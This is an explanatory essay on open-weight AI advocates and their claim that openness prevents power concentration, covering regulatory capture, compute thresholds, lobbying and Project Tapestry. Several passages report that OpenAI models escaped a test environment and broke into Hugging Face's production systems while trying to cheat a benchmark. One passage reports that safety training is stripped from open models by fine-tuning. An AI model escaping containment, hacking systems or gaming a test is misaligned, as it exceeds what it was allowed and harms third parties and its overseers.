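# Open-source advocates and accelerationists on openness as the cure for AI power concentration

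## The claim that open AI prevents concentrated power

Since 2023 a loose group of researchers, investors and companies has argued that the chief danger of artificial intelligence (AI) is control by a few, that safety regulation would produce that control, and that freely available AI models prevent it. The best-known proponents of this view are the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, the investor Marc Andreessen, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They fear what is usually called power concentration, in which a few companies, people or governments gain control over AI and others cannot check their power.

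The view is now one side of a dispute over AI policy in Washington. In the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* grouped the industry's leaders by what they fear most. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia fear a small group of gatekeepers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, fears that dangerous capabilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them.

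### Weights, and what it means to open them

A chatbot runs on a model, a very large mathematical function that a developer fits to text and other data. This training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) compares the weights to dials, and Hyperdimensional's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?* says the largest models have trillions of them. Anyone with the file of weights and the chips to run it has the working model.

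With a closed model, outsiders never get the weights. They send requests to a service run by the developer or a licensed partner and receive answers, and the developer can record or refuse requests, alter the model or close the account. The leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google work this way. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, though usually the training data isn't included. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines, so that patient records never leave the building. A company can fine-tune it, or train it further on the company's own examples, and keep the result. Hardware limits which models a user can run. Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion weights, runs on a laptop, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, but much larger models need servers.

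Nobody can take back a downloaded model, and events in June 2026 showed why some users care. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 but barred users from building competing language models with it, and at first secretly weakened its output for users it believed were doing such research. The US Commerce Department then required a licence for any foreign national to use the model, and Anthropic responded by disabling it for everyone. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), Ng expects the episode to push businesses and governments towards AI that no one else can switch off. Amodei sees a risk in models that can't be recalled. He argues in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that once weights are out, developers can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse.

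"Open source" is a stricter term, though the advocates often use it for open-weight models. In software, it means the freedom to use, study, modify and share a program. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, requires open-source AI developers to release the code, the weights and enough information about the data to study and rebuild the model. Few developers release all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the required information about data, although it also describes a Swiss public consortium that published its weights, data and training code. Fortune (2025) mentions many critics who say that Meta's Llama models, the most prominent open releases of 2023, also fail to meet the definition.

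### The setting of 2023

Meta gave researchers access to the first Llama model in February 2023, and its weights soon leaked online. In July, Meta released Llama 2 free for most commercial uses. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* placed Llama 2 at about the level of GPT-3.5, the model that powered the first version of ChatGPT and that OpenAI had been selling a few months earlier.

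Meanwhile, the leaders of the closed-model companies were asking for rules. In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw those licences. Later that month Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 30 October President Biden ordered developers to report to the government any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and to share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

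LeCun's best-known statement of the case dates from the same days of October. In a post that the forum thread *Regulate Us!* reproduces, he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, in which rules made in the public's name come to serve the companies they regulate. He told the scientists who were warning of doom, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that their campaign would end in a real catastrophe in which "a small number of companies will control AI." Ng told an Australian newspaper that week that large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open source, as LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* reported. The timing strengthened the suspicion, since the executives asking for licences sold closed models and a rival had just begun to give its model away. The suspicion does not account for Hinton and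 Bengio, who had no such product to protect. LeCun accused them of supplying the lobbyists with ammunition.

### Who holds the view

LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, and in 2023 he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He has since left to found the company AMI Labs, and he advises Project Tapestry, an attempt to train a shared open model across many countries. His June 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), shows that his message has hardly changed.

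Ng teaches at Stanford University, co-founded the Google Brain research group and was later chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu. In 2023 he campaigned against rules on AI models themselves. He still does, but he now accepts that AI-assisted hacking, one of the dangers cited in support of such rules, is real.

Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z, and was an early investor in Facebook. He set out his position in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023 and broadened it that October in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. The manifesto endorsed accelerationism, the view that people should develop technology, including AI, as fast as possible. His firm now lobbies for AI start-ups under the name "Little Tech".

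Meta has been less consistent than the three men. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that open source would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Meta later held back its strongest models. In an August 2026 essay on spreading "superintelligence", AI far more capable than people, he announced a return to some open releases.

### The argument in four premises

Assembled from what they have written and said, the shared argument runs as follows.

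1. Control of AI by a few is the greatest danger.
2. Safety regulation produces such control, because incumbents, the companies already established in the market, can bear its costs and shape its rules.
3. Open models keep power spread out.
4. Defenders and existing law can manage the misuse that open models allow.

Advocates of open AI conclude that governments should leave open models unrestricted, with no licence required before release, no ban, and no liability for developers when others misuse the weights.

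The first premise ranks concentrated power above other AI risks. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Zuckerberg said he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks that others discuss. Ng fits the premise less well. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (December 2023) lists concentration of power among the "less catastrophic" harms, beside misinformation and bias. Ng reaches the same conclusion by arguing that the catastrophic danger is very small. For illustration, he put the chance that a leading AI system turns against humanity within a century at under 1 in 1,000, the chance that other systems fail to notice or stop it at under 1 in 100, and the chance that it gains the means to kill everyone at under 1 in 100. The product is under 1 in 10 million. Ng called the assumptions debatable, and the second matters most.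 If the other leading systems share the flaw that made the first go wrong, they are poor safeguards against it, and the figure of 1 in 100 is far too low.

The second premise depends on how compliance costs affect developers of different sizes. Much of the cost of a licence or a reporting duty is the same for a giant as for a ten-person company, and volunteers who give a model away have no revenue to pay it from. Large companies also have the staff to advise the officials who write the rules. Ng called the result pulling up the ladder. In an interview that Fortune (2023) reported, Andreessen described the lobbying as an effort to protect big companies from open source as well as from start-ups, and he borrowed the phrase "Baptists and Bootleggers" for the alliance of sincere reformers with those who profit from reform. The camps have since become less distinct. In July 2026 OpenAI, Google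 and Microsoft joined Meta and Andreessen Horowitz in signing an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asks policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Anthropic did not sign, but it also opposed a blanket ban.

The letter's signatories offer two mechanisms for the third premise. Organisations that run their own copy of a model do not depend on one supplier, and free models force everyone who sells models, chips, cloud services or applications to compete. Both mechanisms require open models good enough to replace closed ones, users with enough compute (the chips and data centres needed to train and run models), and more than one supplier. Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future supports open-source AI, but he told Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*,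 that if everyone used Meta's systems, only Meta would benefit, however open they were.

The fourth premise concerns misuse. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models to find and repair weaknesses first. Ng made the same case in 2023, citing open-source software, where many people can spot a flaw and someone patches it quickly. On biological weapons, he argued instead that a chatbot's advice does not make the laboratory work any easier. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun compares misuse to the spam and scams that came with email, which people learned to deal with.

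The defender's advantage applies to software but not to biology, because people can't be protected from a new pathogen as quickly as software can be patched. Zuckerberg appears to accept this. According to Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, he wants broad access as the remedy for hacking, but for biological risks he wants governments and other institutions to coordinate on how developers release advanced models. Even for software, Ng now sees a legitimate risk that well-funded attackers will exploit weaknesses before defenders can fix them. He wrote this in his newsletter, The Batch, in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had made a large advance in finding flaws in code.

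A person can accept some of these premises and reject others. Someone who accepts the third and rejects the second could want public money for open models and strict rules for the companies that sell closed ones. The conclusion depends most on the fourth premise. Someone who considers concentrated power the greatest danger could still favour holding back a particular model if its release would let a small group cause harm that no defender could stop.

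### Where the holders differ

Andreessen fears a state-protected cartel, in which the government shields a handful of AI companies from competition in return for promises of safety. He thinks this protection is what would keep the cartel in place, because rivals and open models would weaken it in a free market. He therefore asks the state mainly to stay out. In his June 2023 essay, he also called Chinese dominance of AI the single greatest risk.

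LeCun expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and he holds that every assistant has biases. He told the United Nations that if a few companies in the United States and China make all of them, this will damage languages, cultures, political opinion and democracy. Lively competition among those companies would relieve Andreessen's fear but do almost nothing about LeCun's. LeCun hopes for a variety of assistants, which he likens to a varied press, and wants people to build Project Tapestry. As he describes it in Belshaw's transcript, each partner trains on its own data and shares only the resulting parameters, which are combined into a common model that anyone can adapt.

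Zuckerberg fears a single superintelligence, whether it is controlled by a company, by a government or by no human at all, and he denies that any such system could be benevolent. As a safeguard, he proposes a large number of AI agents, each serving a different person or business, that check one another as competitors do in an economy. He also wants several frontier labs (developers of the most capable models) whose models have different values. Open weights are only part of this plan. Much of the access he promises would come through free or cheap services run by Meta, which would have the same powers over them as any other closed provider. Ng's concern has shifted since the Fable 5 episode, and he now stresses the power of any one provider or government to cut off users' access.

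They also accept different amounts of regulation. Andreessen accepts the least, though his firm's policy staff conceded on the a16z podcast that the law should punish harmful uses of AI but not restrict model development. LeCun accepts regulation of products but opposes it for research and development. Ng has developed this distinction the most. He compares a model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender or a weapon, and would regulate the products that contain a model, such as medical devices, lending software and cars. He wants stricter duties for applications that reach more people, and mandatory transparency for the largest platforms. In 2026 he also called a new White House order a "reasonable compromise". Under the order, developers voluntarily share frontier models with the government.

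Zuckerberg wants the government and the leading labs to work closely together instead of having a fixed review before every release, because he thinks even a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead. Meta's board of directors is to approve the company's safety criteria for releases. Bernoff, in *Why I don’t trust Mark Zuckerberg and his “AI future for everyone”*, doubts that such a board would restrain Meta, which has a record of ignoring advice from oversight bodies it set up. He also observes that companies behind in a technology market always argue for openness. That is a reason to scrutinize Meta's motives, but LeCun has continued to argue for openness since leaving the company.

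## Andreessen and Ng on how regulation protects large AI companies

Andreessen's argument that safety rules protect large companies draws on an older idea in economics. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm a16z published in June 2023, he compares supporters of AI regulation to the "Baptists" and "Bootleggers" of Prohibition in the United States in the 1920s. The Baptists sincerely wanted to end the harm that alcohol did. The Bootleggers sold it illegally and did better business once the law closed their legal competitors. Andreessen thinks the Bootleggers usually get the law they want.

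The economist Bruce Yandle introduced the terms in a 1983 article for the magazine *Regulation*. His example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales. Baptists supplied the moral case for it, and bootleggers gained a day each week without legal competition. Yandle wanted to explain why some regulations pass and last, and concluded that durable ones tend to have both kinds of supporter. His theory leaves open whether drink does harm, but it gives a reason to look closely at how a rule works. The Baptists' concern could also have led to harsher penalties for bootlegging, which the bootleggers would have opposed.

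Andreessen's modern example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened the supervision of US banks after the financial crisis and was meant to deal with those that were "too big to fail". In his account, the big banks took over the law and are now "much, much larger". He is right in dollar terms. JPMorgan Chase, the largest, grew from about $2.2 trillion in assets at the end of 2008 to $3.9 trillion at the end of 2023. But the US economy grew slightly faster over those years, and the bank's biggest jump in size came in 2008, before the law passed, when it acquired two failing rivals. Dodd-Frank also put its strictest requirements on the largest banks, which lobbied against much of it.

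Research on small banks supports him better. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found in 2016 that compliance accounted for nearly 9% of non-interest expenses at the smallest community banks and about 3% at the largest community banks. Very few new banks opened after the crisis, and many bankers blamed regulation. But Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich of the Federal Reserve estimated that at least three-quarters of the decline in new banks would have happened without any change in the rules, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking less profitable. So the rules do burden small banks more, but this is weak evidence that the big banks owe their size to Dodd-Frank.

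Andreessen's remedy is to let large companies and start-ups build AI as fast as they can, without the government protecting a cartel of large companies or aiding start-ups. Open-source AI would face no regulatory barriers, and governments would work with companies on defences against misuse. He took this plan to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum in October 2023. That month, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) named regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels among the movement's enemies and wrote that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels."

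Much of the argument depends on that last claim, since a company can also shut out competitors without a regulator's help. The law professor Mark Lemley (2024), in *Free the Market*, lists regulatory capture as one of several methods, along with buying rivals, making products incompatible with those of other companies, and controlling the market for repairs. If some of the other methods work in AI, removing safety rules would leave the concentration in place.

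### Fear as a lobbying weapon

In his October 2023 interview with the *Australian Financial Review*, Ng said that fear of extinction had become "a weapon for lobbyists", as Business Insider reported, and that they were using it to argue for laws that would badly damage the open-source community. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023), Ng said that two bad ideas, that AI could wipe out humanity and that burdensome licensing would make AI safer, had combined to produce proposals to license AI, which "would crush innovation."

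Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. His case answers the charge that the fear is invented, but not the charge that companies exploit a fear others sincerely hold, which is the pattern in the Baptists and Bootleggers story.

Ng's alternative, which he has argued for repeatedly in his newsletter, is to regulate applications. This would address the problem of compliance costs, because the heavy requirements would fall on companies that sell products such as diagnostic tools, not on volunteers who post weights online. It would handle deliberate misuse less well, because someone who downloads a model to break into a hospital's computers sells no product for a regulator to inspect. Prosecutors could charge the attacker under ordinary criminal law, but only after someone had identified them.

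In his October 2023 post, LeCun accused the heads of the closed-model companies of "massive corporate lobbying" (quoted in Tangermann, *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*). He criticized Anthropic again in November 2025, after the company reported a large cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. Senator Chris Murphy had responded to the report by calling for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun said that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into accepting rules that would shut out open models.

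The danger looks more serious now than it did then. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They were trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The incident makes it harder to dismiss warnings about AI hacking as a sales tactic. But it gives no particular reason to restrict open models, since the models that broke in belonged to a closed-model company.

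### What a fixed cost does to a small company

Suppose a licence costs every developer $10 million a year in lawyers, tests and audits. That is about 0.06% of revenue for a company with $17 billion in revenue, but half of revenue for a start-up with $20 million, a share 850 times as large. The large company still comes out ahead if the loss of rivals adds more than $10 million a year to its profit.

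The example assumes that every company pays the same amount, but lawmakers can set lighter duties for smaller companies. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million have the fullest duties, which include publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. If these duties cost $10 million, a company subject to all of them would pay less than 2% of its revenue. The start-up with $20 million would have no duties unless its investors funded a training run above the threshold, and even then its duties would be lighter.

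Amodei makes this point in his own defence in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026). He says that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has backed exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs. Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, had accused him of regulatory capture and predicted long queues of models waiting for government approval. Kahn sides with Amodei and compares AI companies to restaurants. Food safety rules are probably easier for large chains to follow, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but building a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant.

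The exemptions help small companies more than they help open models. Universities and volunteer groups fall below the thresholds, but the strongest American open releases have come from large companies above them, such as Meta. Revenue is also a poor measure of a young company's reach. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, started without a product to sell. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it received $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026 and access to ten times as much compute.

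### What compute thresholds miss

Lawmakers base thresholds on training compute because developers can estimate it before training begins and because large amounts are expensive, so the thresholds spare most small developers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends compute as a first filter for choosing models to examine more closely, not as a measure of danger. The filter's accuracy depends on how closely compute tracks capability, and that relationship is weakening.

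Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A reader replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the strongest models may still exceed 10^26 operations. Even so, a law that relies on that threshold alone would miss models that were among the best in the world when they were released. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that such a threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

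The research group Epoch AI and staff from Google DeepMind explain how this happens in a joint article. When European lawmakers drafted their AI Act, between 90% and 99% of training compute went into the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages now add much more ability for little compute. OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% more compute than GPT-4o, which they think it was based on, but it scored 77% on a test of difficult science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 48%. Developers also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, so that a small model gains ability from a large one whose compute the rules usually don't count. They suggest better measurements, more testing of what models can do, and more regulation of applications or organisations. Their suggestion about applications is close to Ng's view, but they make it because compute is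 hard to measure, not because they suspect regulatory capture.

A fixed threshold also becomes too broad as compute gets cheaper and more developers cross it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A rule that covers a few very large companies today could reach much smaller ones within a few years, as advocates of openness fear, while an efficient developer with a stronger model stays below the threshold.

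Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. This counts against the theory that Anthropic wants rules that bind only its competitors. But a company with Anthropic's revenue could easily afford the extra paperwork, and a lower threshold without a revenue exemption would also cover developers that could not.

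### Who lobbied for what

If large AI companies want regulation because it protects them, they should support it when a legislature is about to pass it. California's SB 1047 was a test of this in 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required safety plans and outside audits, and allowed the state to sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Andreessen Horowitz, Ng and LeCun. Anthropic asked for amendments, and after receiving many of them said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The legislature passed the bill, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts, and the governor vetoed it. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, a limit that protected small developers, when smaller models might be just as dangerous.

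OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, which is strong evidence against the idea that the bill was the large companies' project. The bill could still have hurt open models. Its opponents feared that a developer could be liable for what other people did with a modified copy of its model, a risk that falls mainly on developers who release weights.

Campaign money since then shows the same split among the large companies. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on US elections), began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. It backs candidates who oppose state AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz supplied much of the money together with Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which is the best-known closed-model company. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards.

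The accusers have better evidence from July 2026, when, according to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models, and OpenAI objected to distillation in particular. Both companies stood to gain from closer scrutiny of free competitors. But they still wanted different laws. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported a bill that required independent tests every six months and let the attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

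Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had also each proposed outside testing for frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares their plans. Amodei wants a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, that could block a release. Hassabis prefers a standards body that the industry would pay for and the government would oversee, and Altman suggests an international forum that certifies companies and countries. All three plans target a small class of frontier models, but certification would still be much easier for the three executives' companies than for open-source developers. Hassabis's plan seems the most vulnerable to industry capture, since the companies under review would fund the reviewer.

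The positions shifted again in late July. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones, and the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models. The industry responded with the open-weights letter. None of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, but OpenAI and Google joined within days.

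Their signatures are a problem for a simple version of the capture theory, though signing committed them to little. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* opposes "premature" restrictions without saying when a restriction would stop being premature. It defends distillation as a normal technique but condemns unlawful ways of extracting value from closed models, so both sides of that dispute could sign. Forlini points to the signatories' commercial motives. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and the software company Replit gets cheaper models to build on. She suggests OpenAI may worry about a government that decides which models companies can offer.

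Amodei, who did not sign, opposed a ban in a statement on the Anthropic website. He wrote that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and do nothing to stop attackers, since they are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones.

Such a test could still be harder for open models to pass. Their developers cannot step in after release, so they have to make the weights safe even against users who retrain them. An advocate of openness can fairly object that applying the same test to all models would keep many open ones off the market. Amodei can answer that the difference arises because developers really do lose control of open models, not because of how the rule is written. Whether the test is fair then depends on how dangerous the models are, which we cannot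 determine from the companies' motives.

### What Washington restricted

The strongest federal measures of 2026 applied to closed models. After Anthropic disputed the seriousness of a security flaw that the White House had raised, export controls kept its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). OpenAI then had to work closely with the government before it could release GPT-5.6. Despite his charges against Anthropic, LeCun condemned the export controls and compared them to a ban on the printing press, TechCentral.ie reported.

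Washington does not appear to have banned open models. At the end of July, Axios reported that the administration was close to issuing a voluntary process for reviewing advanced systems. In late November, two House committee chairs were still only recommending that the government bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The threat brought more than 200 companies together, but the regulation Ng and LeCun have predicted since 2023, which shuts out open models, is still mostly a proposal in the United States.

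### Motives and merits

Andreessen admits in the a16z essay that exposing people's motives is not enough and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits. He then makes an exception for those who fear that AI will kill everyone. He suggests that some want credit for the importance of their work, that others are "paid to be doomers", and that the movement resembles a cult. He also argues on the merits that AI has no goals of its own and that its critics cannot say what evidence would prove them wrong. His partner Martin Casado told the Senate forum in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that predictions of human extinction came with little or no data.

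That was a fair complaint in 2023. The Hugging Face break-in has since provided some data about AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. It was far less serious than human extinction, but it was the kind of observable failure that Andreessen had asked the critics to specify.

The test of motives also applies to those who use it. If a salary from a safety organisation makes someone a probable Bootlegger, so does a stake in AI start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that would have to comply with the rules it opposes, and Disconnect, a technology newsletter, points out that the firm was one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before it turned to AI. Meta benefits when its rivals' products become cheap or free. These interests do not make their arguments wrong, just as Anthropic's revenue does not disprove the danger of hacking.

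Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute and a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, shares the suspicion of large companies but not Andreessen's conclusion, and her institute has campaigned for AI regulation. In comments republished by the institute, she said that because the public fears AI, chief executives can no longer oppose every rule, so each of them now tries to get into "the driver's seat". For someone who holds her view, the danger of regulatory capture is a reason to keep the companies from writing the rules, and Andreessen would have to show that no legislature can do that.

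## Why LeCun and Meta think wide access is safer than control by a few

LeCun and Zuckerberg both argue that no small group should be trusted with control of the most capable AI. LeCun mainly worries that such a group would shape what people read and believe, while Zuckerberg mainly worries that it could overpower others.

### LeCun's case for many assistants

In Belshaw's transcript, LeCun says people who once went to a library or a primary source now ask an AI assistant. He expects smart glasses to take this further, until the assistant hears and sees whatever its owner does. This growing reliance is why he fears biased assistants. Developers choose the text a model learns from and the answers they reward, so every assistant has some bias on politics, religion and history. A biased newspaper does limited harm when readers can buy a different one, but if a whole country gets its information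 through two or three assistants, their developers have more influence than any newspaper owner.

LeCun's argument applies even to a company that tries hard to be neutral, because it would still have to settle on one way of answering disputed questions for billions of people. A regulator could order the company to correct its biases, but the regulator would then hold the power that LeCun fears. Since most countries cannot afford to train a leading model, he concludes that they need a shared open one to fine-tune for their own languages and outlooks.

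The comparison with the press is imperfect because rival newspapers do their own reporting, while assistants fine-tuned from the same model all inherit its knowledge and gaps. LeCun's case therefore depends on how deeply fine-tuning can change a model.

### What Project Tapestry has produced

While at Meta, LeCun tried and failed to persuade the company's leaders to help build a shared model of this kind. In April 2026 the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition with more than 200 member organisations, launched Project Tapestry with LeCun as chief science adviser. He thinks ordinary open-weight releases do too little. In a statement on the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page, he complains that most of the world downloads the finished model and "almost no one shapes the process."

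Tapestry uses federated training, which runs in rounds. Each partner trains a copy of the current shared model on its own computers and sends back the new weights. A central team merges the weights, in the simplest version by averaging them, and the next round starts from the merged model. Partners keep their own documents, but researchers have shown that weight updates can reveal some of the data used to train them, so a hospital or ministry would need extra protection.

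The first trial ended on 1 September 2026. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models without moving training data. With total training held constant, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse. This is a practical problem, because frequent merging between continents needs fast, reliable connections. The Indian site also had better hardware than the Australian one, finished its data first, and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. A coalition of rich and poor countries could face the same imbalance on a larger scale.

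The researchers gave a model further training on culturally grounded data. It then answered surveys about values differently but behaved much the same in open-ended use, such as writing, summarising and giving advice, which is how people mostly use assistants. This failure is the most important result for LeCun's argument, because if tuning changes only the survey answers, assistants built for a hundred different countries could still behave much the same. A single early experiment can't settle this, and the partners have made it a main question for the next stage.

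At the end of November, the AI Alliance listed no released model. It planned a small model by the end of 2026 and an attempt at a frontier-scale one from the summer of 2027, if the partners could find the compute, data and money. LeCun told the United Nations that people will use the best system available, so Tapestry will have to compete on quality to provide the variety he wants.

### Zuckerberg's balance of power

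Zuckerberg first made the argument in full in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a July 2024 letter. He treated small-time criminals and hostile states as separate problems. If everyone has models of a similar generation, he argued, governments and large institutions can use their greater compute to check criminals who have less. He thought spies from states such as China would steal closed models anyway, since the files fit on a thumb drive. Keeping models closed would then leave the leading ones with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while universities and start-ups would have no access to them.

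Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* extends this argument to superintelligence with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, the essay argues, justice would be fairer than it is now, when the side with more money often has the better lawyer. One person with a superintelligence for hacking could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix the weaknesses in every system. The essay concludes that the most dangerous course is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons sound.

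He rejects any single superintelligence because people's values conflict, so it would have to put some values above others. This is a strong objection to giving one system final authority. It is weaker against a plan to restrict a few dangerous abilities, because people with very different values could all support such a plan.

The lawyer example depends on both sides having equally good lawyers. Meta plans to offer free versions of its AI and auction extra compute, so a richer litigant could buy more hours of superintelligent work. Someone who now has no lawyer would still be better off.

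For security, Zuckerberg wants defenders to have more compute than attackers and sometimes better models, rather than equality. He proposes that labs give the government checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and engineers who can help it repair critical systems before the public release. This would give defenders a head start, but it would also give the government the newest models before anyone else, even though the plan is partly meant to prevent government tyranny.

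### When attackers have the advantage

Even with a good AI model, defenders still have to install the fixes for the flaws it finds. In March 2017 Microsoft published a fix for a flaw in Windows, and two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable computers across Britain's National Health Service, because many organisations had not updated. Wide access to AI would help a hospital find its weak points, but attackers need only one that nobody has fixed. Zuckerberg expects the problem to disappear once superintelligence can make most of the world's code verifiably secure. Until then, it matters a great deal whether attackers or defenders get a new ability first.

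Safety work before release matters more for open weights because, as Amodei objects, developers can't recall or update them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) acknowledges this problem, and Meta gave the model additional safety training before releasing its weights. But researchers have repeatedly removed such training from open models with a little fine-tuning. Meta also released the weights before its full evaluation report was ready, too late for any alarming findings in the report to stop the release.

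Zuckerberg's best reply comes from the Hugging Face break-in, in which the attacking models were closed. He points out in Meta's essay that companies dealing with such incidents have relied on widely available open models to patch their systems. The case shows that defenders benefit from models they control, but not whether attackers or defenders would gain more from the release of a much stronger model.

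Zuckerberg's argument is harder to defend for biology, where he admits there are few precedents for judging the risk. He observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. Lack of skill may explain this just as well. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed people on the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had earlier sprayed anthrax over part of the city, but nobody died because the strain was harmless. A group like that does not need a financial motive, and a capable model could give it expert advice.

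Defence is also slower in biology. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. Most of that time went on trials and manufacturing, so more intelligence would have saved little of it. Zuckerberg wants faster approval of treatments and tighter control of dangerous physical materials. Both are sensible, and the second restricts access, though to materials rather than knowledge. He adds that if harmful examples begin to appear, "we should adjust our strategy." That could work with a closed model, but with an open one the adjustment could affect only the next release.

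### LeCun's low opinion of language models

LeCun told the United Nations that the dangers of hacking and biological weapons are "very widely overstated." One of his reasons is that he thinks large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are mainly good at storing knowledge and repeating it when asked. He makes exceptions for coding and mathematics, where they can "invent new things a little bit" because the reasoning takes place in symbols and a computer can check the answer. He thinks AI systems can improve themselves in those two fields and hardly anywhere else.

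Results from later in 2026 suggest that he underrated them. In October, OpenAI's models went well beyond a little invention by proving the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). AI has also improved at work that a computer can't easily check. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best AI agent matched or beat a human professional on only 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

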